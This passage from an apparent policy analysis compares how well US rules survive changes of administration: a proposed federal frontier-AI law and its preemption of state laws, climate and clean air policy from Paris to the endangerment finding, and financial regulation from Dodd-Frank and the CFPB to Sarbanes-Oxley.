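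The emergency power would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could come sooner and would lapse after 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), no federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. Anthropic had none of these protections when Commerce used export controls against it in June. But a future secretary could still use export controls by giving a different reason.

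Trahan's office acknowledges that the preemption clause, Section 9, targets laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. The clause would probably preempt those states' rules on safety plans, incident reports and audits, although a state could argue that the word "new" exempts laws already in force. The states' whistleblower protections would probably remain in force because they fall outside the three areas the clause lists.

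Public Knowledge, a consumer technology group that had objected to the June draft, supported the narrower clause, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. ARI welcomed some of the changes but still opposed the clause. It pointed out that the state duties would lapse immediately, while the market of licensed verifiers would take years to build. It also objected that the limit on states had become permanent.

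The timing objection is strong because the bill gives Commerce 180 days to write three sets of rules, including the minimum standards for safety frameworks and the licensing system for verifiers. A typical major rule takes more than twice that long. Postponing Section 9 until the first licences were issued would fix much of the problem with little disadvantage to the companies.

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September.

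### The midterms and floor preemption

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The party gained six governorships, for a total of 30. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed Section 9 to floor preemption, which would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one. Politico reported that the new version would also require reporting and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. She has not yet released the full text.

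The change weakens the original bargain, which offered companies one set of rules in return for heavier duties. Under a floor, they would take on the heavier duties and might still face different rules in each state. Courts would also have to decide when a state law is "more protective". A 72-hour reporting deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but a law that required fewer, more detailed reports would be harder to compare.

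### One national standard or many

Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued at a panel on 1 December that states may each define AI products differently and that the resulting costs would hurt small companies most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It also estimates that preemption would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes.

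A better argument for a federal standard is that a catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border. Fiefia accepts this and would leave catastrophic risk to the federal government, with the states handling children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Federal agencies also have classified information and testers that no state can match.

However, the states acted while Congress didn't, and they can correct their laws faster. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the panel. Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections nationally and leave courts to settle direct conflicts.

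The argument that state laws create a patchwork is weakest for the frontier laws, because the three statutes are similar and apply to a few very rich companies. A developer can satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point. The argument is stronger against the many state laws on chatbots, hiring and synthetic media that apply to small firms, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those in place.

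### Would a federal statute be safer?

If Congress replaced the three state frontier laws with its own, opponents would have to repeal one law instead of three. But a federal repeal is harder than a single state repeal because it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. A majority might try to avoid that requirement by using a budget bill, as with the 2025 moratorium.

Opponents might be able to weaken the FRONTIER Act without repealing it. An official chosen by the commerce secretary would license the verifiers and write the minimum standards. A hostile official could license verifiers slowly and raise the thresholds that decide which developers the act covers, as long as it still covered those whose work presents catastrophic risk. The summary mentions no power to lower the thresholds. CAISI's record since 2025 suggests how far the commerce secretary can weaken a safety body without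 closing it.

The bill's sponsors answer this in part by pointing out that state attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties. Trahan's office argued in June that this would keep the federal government from being a "single point of failure". State enforcement would help if the Justice Department refused to bring cases, but it would help much less if the Commerce Department had licensed no verifiers, because an attorney general could hardly punish a company for failing to hire one.

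In the worst case under the July bill, a later Congress would repeal the duties but leave Section 9 in place, and neither the federal government nor the states would regulate catastrophic risk. The June draft largely avoided that danger because its main duties and its limit on the states would have expired together, and the state laws would probably then have become enforceable again.

Floor preemption gives the best protection because stronger state laws would stay in force even if Congress or Commerce weakened the federal one. It is probably also the hardest version to pass. Even with 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. They would also need either the signature of a president who has asked Congress to keep states out of AI development, or 11 more senators and about 31 more House members to override his veto. None of the three speakers on the December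 panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

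## US climate and clean air policy across administrations

The main AI safety instruments are at most three years old, and few have faced a hostile government with the power to end them. US climate policy has a longer record. The presidency changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025, and each new president set out to undo much of his predecessor's climate policy.

### The Paris Agreement

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country promised to set its own target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. President Obama joined in 2016 without seeking Senate approval, because he considered it an agreement a president could make alone. This made joining quick, but it also let the next president decide whether to stay in.

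Trump announced in June 2017 that the US would leave the Paris Agreement, but it remained a member until 4 November 2020 (Folha de Pernambuco, *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago*, 2026). A country can't give notice in its first three years in the agreement, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and the US became a member again in February 2021, after 107 days outside. When Trump ordered a second exit in January 2025, the three-year restriction had expired, so the US only had to give a year's notice, and it left on 27 January 2026.

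The Paris Agreement's exit clause gave it more protection than Biden's AI order had, since that order ended the day Trump revoked it. But the clause protected only US membership. Countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them, so the first Trump administration could ignore the American target while the US was still a member.

Repeated reversals also made American promises less credible. At the UN climate talks in Turkey in November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, recalled telling foreign partners that Trump's first withdrawal was "an aberration", according to Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance*. Democrats at the talks promised that the US would return again.

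Rejoining the Paris Agreement could be harder than it was last time. Trump has also begun to leave the 1992 UN climate convention, which, unlike the Paris Agreement, the Senate approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) gives 2027 as the exit date. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both, and lawyers disagree about whether that would take a new Senate vote.

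### The Clean Power Plan

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed the Clean Power Plan in June 2014 and finalized it in August 2015. It set carbon dioxide limits for each state's existing power plants, on the assumption that utilities could shift from coal to gas and renewables. It was meant to cut the sector's emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030.

On 9 February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan by five votes to four, before any lower court had ruled on whether it was legal. Trump's EPA repealed it in 2019 and wrote a weaker rule that covered only improvements at individual power plants. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national air rules, threw out both the repeal and the replacement in January 2021, on Trump's last full day in office.

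The Supreme Court overturned that decision in June 2022 in *West Virginia v. EPA*, holding that Congress had not clearly authorised EPA to make utilities change their mix of fuels. The Court applied the "major questions doctrine", under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide something of vast economic and political significance.

The plan never took effect, but the country met its goal well before 2030 as gas plants and renewables replaced coal, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's EPA repeals pollution limits on fossil fuel power plants* (2026). Some utilities may have closed coal plants sooner because they expected the rule. Cheap gas probably mattered more, which suggests the target was modest.

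Biden's EPA tried again in 2024, requiring coal plants that would run for the long term, and new gas plants that run most of the time, to cut their emissions as much as capturing 90% of their carbon dioxide would, starting in 2032. EPA (2026) announced the repeal of most of that rule on 14 September, more than five years before the capture-based limits would have taken effect. Environmental groups sued within hours of the repeal's publication, and a coalition of mostly Democratic states and cities followed on 1 October (Setty, 2026, *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*).

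National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) explains that EPA justified the repeal mainly by arguing that carbon capture was unproven and too expensive. Courts still give agencies some leeway on such technical findings, which improves the repeal's chance of surviving a legal challenge. But a later EPA could reach the opposite finding based on new evidence.

On the same day, EPA proposed repealing all the remaining standards, arguing that the Clean Air Act does not authorize it to regulate power plants' greenhouse gases. This broader repeal would be harder to defend because, since the 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading. If they agreed with EPA, though, no later administration could bring such rules back without a new law from Congress.

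### The 2009 endangerment finding

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act lets EPA regulate greenhouse gases as air pollutants and that the agency could refuse to do so only for reasons grounded in the statute. In December 2009, EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" required EPA to set standards for new vehicles and supported its later rules for power plants and oil and gas sites.

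The endangerment finding survived a court challenge in 2012 and Trump's first term. His second administration published a proposal to rescind it on 1 August 2025 and the final rule on 18 February 2026, 201 days later. That is half the median time for major rules in the Cato Institute's data. The final rule also ended every federal greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks, though EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) states that rules on traditional air pollutants are unaffected.

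In its proposal, EPA disputed the science, relying on a report from five scientists chosen by the Energy Department. A federal court ruled that the department had broken the law on open meetings and balanced membership, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. In the final rule, EPA argued instead that the Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, and that American vehicles emit too little for regulation to matter.

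The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) calls these arguments weak, although its author once drafted a Cato Institute brief making the same case about the Act. He argues that the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2007 and rarely revisits its interpretations of statutes. EPA may be hoping that the current justices will rule differently. Nilsen's *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* (2026) reports that none of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the court, while three of the four dissenters are.

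The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026 (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). By then health groups, states, cities and an electric vehicle trade association had sued. Some challengers asked the D.C. Circuit to postpone the main arguments while EPA considered their requests to reopen the rule (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*). They complained that EPA had added its modelling after public comment closed.

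In mid-August the court still hadn't set a schedule for those arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on a blog hostile to climate regulation. On 5 October it refused young plaintiffs' request to suspend the repeal in the meantime (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*, 2026). The standards therefore remain repealed during the case, which one of the challengers' lawyers expected to last a few years. But a slow case may also help the challengers, because a president elected in 2028 could reconsider the repeal before the Supreme Court rules on it.

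### The Clean Air Act of 1970

All these rules rest on the Clean Air Act, which Congress passed quickly. President Nixon asked for a stronger air pollution law in February 1970 and signed the act on 31 December. The House had passed its version by 374 to 1, and the Senate had passed its own by 73 to 0.

The Reagan administration tried to loosen the Clean Air Act in the early 1980s but failed in Congress. In 1990 another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed amendments that extended it to acid rain and many more toxic chemicals. Emissions of the six most common pollutants have fallen by more than three-quarters since 1970, while the economy has grown several times over.

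Some of this durability comes from how Congress wrote the Clean Air Act. It requires EPA to act, often by a set date, and lets citizens sue when the agency doesn't. EPA must review its limits on common pollutants every five years, which gives friendly administrations regular chances to tighten them and keeps hostile ones from simply ignoring them. States write the plans for meeting the limits, so they have their own staff and permit systems.

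These features can protect a rule even from the agency that wrote it. In 2024 Biden's EPA tightened the limit on fine soot particles, and 25 states and several business groups sued. Trump's EPA then told the court that the agency had lacked the power to set the limit the way it did. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit anyway, according to Shapiro and Burrus, who ask the Supreme Court in *Amicus Brief* to overturn that decision.

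The Clean Air Act has done much less for climate policy. Congress has never clearly settled whether EPA may use it to limit carbon dioxide. In April 2011 the House voted to bar EPA from doing so, but a matching proposal failed in the Senate on a 50–50 vote. EPA's climate rules for vehicles and power plants have therefore depended on how judges and officials read provisions written for smog and soot.

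### The Inflation Reduction Act

In 2022 Congress enacted its own climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, which worked mainly through subsidies. Democrats passed it through budget reconciliation with no Republican votes, and Vice President Harris broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate.

In July 2025, almost three years after the Inflation Reduction Act became law, Republicans also used budget reconciliation to cut it back. Vice President Vance broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate, as Vice President Harris had in 2022. The Senate had just removed a moratorium on state AI laws from the same bill. The cuts were projected to save roughly half a trillion dollars over a decade.

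| Support in the 2022 law | After July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Credits for buying electric cars | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Credits for home insulation, heat pumps and rooftop solar | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Only for projects that started construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027 |
| New nuclear, geothermal, hydropower and battery storage | Kept in full for projects that start construction by the end of 2033 |
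| Existing nuclear plants | Kept |
| Factories making batteries and clean energy parts | Mostly kept, ending early for wind parts |
| Carbon capture | Kept, with better terms for companies that use the captured gas |
| Low-carbon fuels | Extended by two years, to 2029 |
| Hydrogen | Projects must start construction before 2028, not 2033 |
| Grants | Congress took back much of the money that agencies had not yet committed |

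New limits on suppliers linked to China and a few other countries apply to many of the surviving credits. The law left most of the money for home energy rebates, which states hand out, untouched because the Energy Department had already committed it. Grants under signed agreements should have been safe too, but agencies cancelled many of them. The largest case involved $20 billion that Biden's EPA had awarded to nonprofit lenders, who were still fighting for it in court in early 2026.

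Supporters had expected some Republicans to defend the spending, since most of the new factories went to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking colleagues to protect the energy credits. Nearly all of them then voted for the final bill, which passed the House 218 to 214 and would have failed if two of them had voted no instead.

The pressure still won concessions. The House's first version would have given wind and solar developers 60 days to start construction, and the final law gave them a year. The credits that survived best mostly pay established companies every year, for each battery cell made or ton of carbon captured, whereas a family that has bought an electric car has already received its credit and has no further stake in it. Wind and solar companies were large and organised but still lost, probably because Trump had made opposing wind and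 solar a matter of party loyalty.

Farm conservation shows that people who defend a climate programme because it pays them may want the payments more than the climate policy. The 2022 law gave farmers extra money for practices that reduce emissions. In 2025 Congress moved the unspent money into ordinary conservation programmes, so farmers kept their payments, but it dropped the climate condition.

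### Voluntary programmes

From the 1990s, the EPA also ran many programmes in which companies promised to pollute less in return for publicity or technical help. These programmes are hard to evaluate because companies that volunteer may already be cutting pollution, so researchers have to estimate what the same companies would have done without them.

*Reality Check* (2007), edited by Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer of Resources for the Future, collected evaluations of voluntary programmes in the US, Europe and Japan. None of the contributors found convincing evidence of dramatic improvement, and the typical gain was around 5%. The editors found it hard to argue for voluntary programmes where a government wants a major change in behaviour. Pizer, Morgenstern and Jhih-Shyang Shih (2011) later studied Climate Wise, an EPA energy-saving scheme for manufacturers, and found almost no lasting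 effect on members' energy costs.

The best-known scheme, 33/50, began in 1991. EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. They met the final goal a year early. But the baseline predated the programme by three years, so some of the cuts came before any company had made a pledge. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) also pointed out that the Clean Air Act already required companies to phase out two of the chemicals. When she excluded those and weighted the rest by their danger to health, she found that the programme hadn't reduced emissions in most industries.

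Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own safety code, were cutting pollution more slowly than non-members. The code had no penalties at the time, so a company could join for the reputation and change little.

Most of the EPA schemes ended without opposition. The 33/50 programme ended on its target date, and EPA merged Climate Wise into another programme around 2000. Performance Track, which rewarded companies for doing more than the law required, closed in 2009, after EPA's inspector general found that only two of 30 sampled members had met all their commitments. Obama's EPA, which wanted stronger climate policy, closed the Bush-era Climate Leaders programme in 2011.

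Energy Star, the efficiency label on appliances, is the main program to have survived. Congress wrote it into statute in 2005, and manufacturers value it because it helps them sell products. When EPA drew up plans in 2025 to end it, manufacturers and builders lobbied to keep it, and it was still in place at the end of the year.

### Rushed repeals in court

New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, which generally favours regulation, tracked lawsuits over agency actions under the first Trump administration. The agencies lost about 78% of roughly 250 cases. Earlier administrations usually lost closer to 30%.

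The count is a rough measure because it covers all agencies and many subjects besides the environment, and it treats a case as lost if the agency withdrew its action after someone sued. Opponents also choose to sue over the weakest decisions. Even so, the gap is large, and many of the losses came from agencies skipping required procedures. In 2017, for example, EPA tried to suspend a rule on methane leaks without public comment. The D.C. Circuit blocked the suspension within weeks, in July, because EPA had no legal ground for skipping comment.

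The second Trump administration has taken some of the same risks. In October 2026 D.C. Circuit judges seemed doubtful about how EPA had extended deadlines for cutting methane from oil and gas sites, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*. EPA was more careful with the power plant repeal, taking 15 months and choosing the grounds that courts are most likely to accept, so the old loss rate may not predict how these cases will end.

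A court win against a repeal can also come too late. Unless judges suspend the repeal or rule on it quickly, companies stop complying while the case continues, as carmakers are now free to do.

### Investment and state power

Companies' spending on compliance can protect a rule even when the courts do not. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against EPA's 2012 limits on mercury from power plants because EPA had not properly considered the cost, but by then most plants had installed the equipment to meet them. When Trump's EPA reopened the rule in 2018, the utilities asked it to keep the limits because they had spent about $18 billion and wanted to recover it from customers. EPA withdrew its legal justification for the rule in 2020 but kept the limits.

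Alden Meyer of the climate think tank E3G thinks Trump has slowed the US shift to clean energy but not reversed it. He said in Exame's *COP31* (2026) that more than 90% of new US investment in electricity generation in 2025 went to clean sources. Meyer also thinks states and cities can't replace the federal government, because they can't join treaties or spend federal money abroad.

States' power under the Clean Air Act depends on the source of the pollution. They can set stricter limits than EPA's on factories and power plants, an early example of floor preemption. For new vehicles, the act allows only the federal standard and California's, which other states may copy. California needs an EPA waiver for each new standard. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia follow at least some of California's standards, according to Mondaq's *District Court Enjoins EPA From Reclassifying California's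 Clean Air Act Waivers* (2026).

In 2025 Republicans got around this arrangement. EPA sent three of California's waivers to Congress as rules, although it had not called them rules when it granted them. This allowed Congress to cancel them by simple majority under the Congressional Review Act, and Trump signed the resolutions in June. A year later EPA tried the same with four more waivers. A federal judge blocked the attempt in September 2026, but the order binds only EPA and doesn't stop Congress from voting. The administration has appealed (Goldberg, 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*).

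Repealing federal rules can also make state rules harder to challenge. Skadden's *The Future Of Climate Change Regulation And Litigation* (2026) argues that if EPA has no authority over greenhouse gases, companies have a weaker case that federal law displaces state climate laws. Partly for that reason, the American Petroleum Institute and other big industry groups had not pushed to repeal the endangerment finding. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor who advised Obama, told Nilsen that industry's "sweet spot" was "a weak EPA with weak regulation".

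The point is already before the Supreme Court, which was due to hear argument on 5 October on whether Boulder County, Colorado, can sue oil companies for climate damage under state law, according to National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026).

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Several parts of the climate record resemble what has happened to AI policy. Obama and Biden could join the Paris Agreement with a signature, and Trump could leave it with one, just as he revoked Biden's AI order. Opponents stopped the Clean Power Plan and the carbon capture standards before any plant had to comply, much as Colorado's legislators replaced their AI law before it took effect. The record of the voluntary schemes gives reason to be wary of AI companies' pledges, although the benefits of a pledge to prevent rare catastrophes would be harder to measure than tons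 of toxic waste.

A president who wanted to make frontier developers meet safety standards would have to rely on an old statute, and under *West Virginia v. EPA* courts could ask whether Congress had clearly granted that power. Biden's reporting requirement was less vulnerable to that objection because it only collected information.

The largest difference between climate and AI policy is that AI has no equivalent of the Clean Air Act. When the Supreme Court struck down the Clean Power Plan's approach, the statute still required EPA to act, and the agency issued another rule two years later. After Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, no law required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers. The 2007 ruling on greenhouse gases began when EPA refused a petition and the petitioners challenged the refusal in court, as the Act allowed, but nobody can sue Commerce for failing to regulate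 frontier models.

The state frontier AI laws fill only a little of this gap. California's agencies can't set safety standards under SB 53, though New York's new office can write binding rules.

Frontier developers have also made few investments in compliance that they would want to protect. A utility that has paid for a scrubber wants its competitors to pay for one too, but a developer can stop publishing a safety framework at almost no cost. Illinois's audits could change this slightly from 2028, because auditors would then have a financial interest in keeping the requirement.

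Delay probably also does more damage to AI rules than to power plant rules. The dispute over power plants has lasted twelve years, but many of the plants operating in 2014 still burn coal or gas, so a rule that survived would still have something to regulate. If a court challenge delayed a frontier AI rule for even three years, the rule would apply to a different generation of models, and its thresholds might no longer identify the dangerous ones.

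## US financial regulation across administrations

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed a detailed law regulating banks, something it has never done for greenhouse gases. President Obama signed the law, the Dodd-Frank Act, on 21 July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The Senate had passed the final text by 60 to 39 and the House by 237 to 192, with three Republicans in favour in each chamber.

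The Dodd-Frank Act was 848 pages long and left agencies to write nearly 400 rules. Its opponents have never repealed it, but they have weakened its supervision of large banks, its limits on trading and its consumer agency, each by a different method.

### Supervision of large banks

Dodd-Frank put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. These banks had to rely less on borrowed money, keep more assets they could quickly turn into cash, and undergo regular stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession.

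By 2018 even some supporters of the Dodd-Frank Act thought its $50 billion asset threshold for stricter bank regulation was too low. The Senate voted 67 to 31 that March to raise the main threshold to $250 billion, with 17 members of the Democratic caucus in favour. The House passed the bill by 258 to 159 in May, and Trump signed it two days later. Roughly two dozen banks escaped the stricter rules, according to *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018). The Fed could still apply those rules to particular banks with more than $100 billion in assets.

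John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, accepted that the old threshold was probably too low but worried that the new one was too high. He pointed out that Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the 2008 crisis, would have fallen between the two.

Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed on 10 March 2023. The Fed's review found that the 2018 law and the Fed's own looser rules of 2019 had lowered the standards for the bank and made supervisors less assertive. It estimated that the bank would have fallen short of the older liquidity requirement by December 2022. Michael Barr, who led the review, had a stake in its findings because he had helped write Dodd-Frank, but he also blamed the bank's managers, and supervisors who had seen problems and acted too slowly.

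Regulators proposed higher capital requirements for banks above $100 billion in July 2023. After a long industry campaign against the proposal, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced a much weaker version in September 2024. Neither version was final when Trump returned to office. Since then, two bank regulators have adopted a rule that focuses their supervision and enforcement on material financial risks, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026).

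### The Volcker rule

Dodd-Frank also barred banks from trading securities for their own profit and restricted their ownership of hedge funds. Five agencies took until December 2013 to write the detailed rule, named after former Fed chairman Paul Volcker. Banks had until July 2015 to comply, five years after Obama signed the act.

The House voted to repeal the ban in June 2017, but the Senate didn't take up the bill. The 2018 law exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets and left the ban in place for the rest.

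Regulators did more to loosen the Volcker Rule than Congress did. Under their 2013 regulations, they presumed that a bank was trading for its own account if it held a position for less than 60 days, unless the bank showed otherwise. In 2019 they dropped that presumption and added the opposite one for positions held for 60 days or longer. In 2020 they let banks invest in more kinds of funds, including venture capital funds.

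Coffee worried that the 2019 changes, then still proposals, would make compliance vary from bank to bank. But he doubted that speculative trading at banks would return to its pre-2008 level, because many highly paid traders had moved to hedge funds. They left partly because they expected bonus limits, which regulators never imposed. A rule can therefore have lasting effects on an industry even if regulators later weaken it or never adopt it.

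Because Congress left the ban itself in the statute, a later set of regulators could tighten the rule again without a new law.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises lenders and sues those that mistreat customers. Congress designed it to withstand hostile politicians by giving it a single director, whom the president could remove only for cause, and funding it through the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations.

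In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that the president could remove the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only for cause, partly because the bureau's structure had no historical precedent, as *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) recounts. The Court upheld the bureau's funding arrangement by seven votes to two in 2024.

Mick Mulvaney, Trump's first appointee to run the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had called it a "sick, sad joke", and Coffee wrote in 2018 that it was in a deep freeze. Its recovery under Biden is good evidence for the value of a statute, because he could appoint a new director without asking Congress to rebuild the agency.

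Trump's second administration went much further. In February 2025 the bureau's leaders ordered staff to stop work, which paused 274 examinations and 189 monitoring exercises, according to inspector general findings reported in Mondaq's *Inspector General Releases Report On Impact Of CFPB Cutbacks*. The administration then tried to lay off about 90% of the staff, but courts intervened. In July 2025 Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by almost half, in the same budget law that ended many clean energy credits.

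That November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel made a legal argument for cutting off the bureau's remaining funding. By law, that funding comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The office read this to mean profits after interest costs and concluded that there was nothing to request, because the Fed was running at a loss. Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, stopped asking for money.

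Three federal judges rejected the Office of Legal Counsel's (OLC) reading of the CFPB funding statute between December 2025 and September 2026, holding that "earnings" meant revenue before expenses. The most recent of them also held that the director has a duty to request the money the bureau reasonably needs, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. Congress had protected the bureau from congressional budget politics, but its funding still depended on a request from a director whom the president could choose.

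Courts have also delayed the layoffs at the CFPB. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit declined to let the administration immediately dismiss about half of the agency's remaining staff, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*. In July a judge froze the plan until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry (2026), in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

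The Senate banking committee voted 13 to 11 in September to approve Trump's nominee for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Capital One executive Brian Johnson. Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reported Democrats' objection that he was too close to the industry. The bureau had dropped a lawsuit against Capital One in February 2025, six weeks after filing it. There is no sign that the full Senate had voted on Johnson by the start of December.

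GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, measured what was left of the bureau. The table combines the report's findings with its staff numbers, as cited in Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*.

| Measure | Earlier level | Under the new priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,748 in January 2025 | 1,069 in July 2026, with a plan for 556 |
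| New enforcement cases | Between 8 and 56 a year | One between April 2025 and October 2026 |
| Examinations already under way | Continuing | 83% closed |
| Enforcement cases already open | Continuing | 57% dismissed or withdrawn |

The one new case ended with a $1 fine against Synapse, a financial technology company that couldn't account for at least $60 million of customers' deposits. Synapse was bankrupt, but a fine of any size can let victims draw on a federal compensation fund. Refunds are a better measure of the change. In 2024 the bureau ordered Navy Federal Credit Union to return $80.2 million to its members, but it cancelled the order in July 2025. According to Popular Information, the credit union has paid none of the money.

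The CFPB told GAO that it was reducing the burden on companies and respecting the limits of its authority. National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift in the Bureau's Regulatory* (2026) summarises the bureau's report to Congress, in which it says it now concentrates on fraud with identifiable victims. A new administration may choose its own priorities, but that alone makes it hard to explain a single new case in about 18 months.

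The staff fell by almost 40% through retirements and voluntary departures, without a mass layoff. Judges could stop the administration from dismissing employees, but they couldn't make people stay at an agency whose leaders wanted to close it.

Dodd-Frank protected the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau best where it set a specific duty. It requires the bureau to have a unit that collects and answers complaints. The unit's staff stopped work for three weeks in early 2025 and then resumed, although by June 2026 about 3,800 complaints had waited more than 30 days to be routed. The law sets no minimum number of examinations or lawsuits, and both collapsed. The same lack of specific statutory duties left the commerce secretary free to redirect the AI Safety Institute.

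State attorneys general and private lawyers are taking up some of the bureau's work. *The CFPB Has Retreated, But The Consumer Financial Services Protection Enforcement Ecosystem* (2026), from Ballard Spahr, a law firm that represents financial companies, describes a District of Columbia Bar course on bringing cases the bureau has abandoned. But the bureau's retreat also hurts states. They depend on its complaints and data, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026), and GAO found that the bureau had stopped joining multistate examinations.

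### A fast law that lasted

The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001 after hiding huge debts with its auditor's approval. In June 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed its own accounting fraud, which ended most of the remaining resistance to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act passed the House 423 to 3 and the Senate 99 to 0, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July 2002, 240 days after Enron's bankruptcy filing.

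Sarbanes-Oxley made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, appoints its members, and fees on public companies and brokers fund the board.

The act's most disputed part was section 404(b), which requires an auditor to check a company's internal controls. The board at first demanded a full audit, which proved too costly for small companies. Regulators relaxed the standard, and Congress exempted the smallest companies in 2010 and many newly listed ones in 2012. Haste probably caused this flaw, but Congress corrected it and kept the requirement for large companies.

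In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work into the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill, and the Senate dropped it. The parliamentarian had also blocked a plan to cut the consumer bureau's funding cap to zero.

Officials couldn't abolish the audit board, but it has lost some independence, partly because they changed its leadership as they did at the consumer bureau. In July 2025 the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, forced out the board's head. The commission later replaced most of the board's members and cut its 2026 budget by about 9%.

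How quickly Congress passed these laws doesn't by itself explain how well they lasted. Sarbanes-Oxley became law eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, and its main duties have stayed in place for 24 years. Dodd-Frank took almost three times as long after Lehman's collapse, yet within eight years Congress had cut back the bank supervision it required. The Clean Air Act, which also passed quickly, has lasted too.

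Sarbanes-Oxley may have had other advantages. It passed almost unanimously, so neither party could campaign on repealing the other's law. The Senate banking committee held ten hearings before drafting its bill, so the work was quick but careful. The act also gave accounting firms a reason to defend it, because they earn fees from the audits it requires. Dodd-Frank relied much more on rules that agencies still had to write, which gave banks years to lobby on each one. With only two laws to compare, nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

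### The SEC's voluntary programme

Before the 2008 crisis, the SEC had power over the brokerage arms of the big investment banks but not over their parent companies. In 2004 it offered to let the brokerages use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed if their parents opted into SEC supervision. The EU was about to require foreign financial groups operating there to have a supervisor, which gave the banks another reason to join. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley did.

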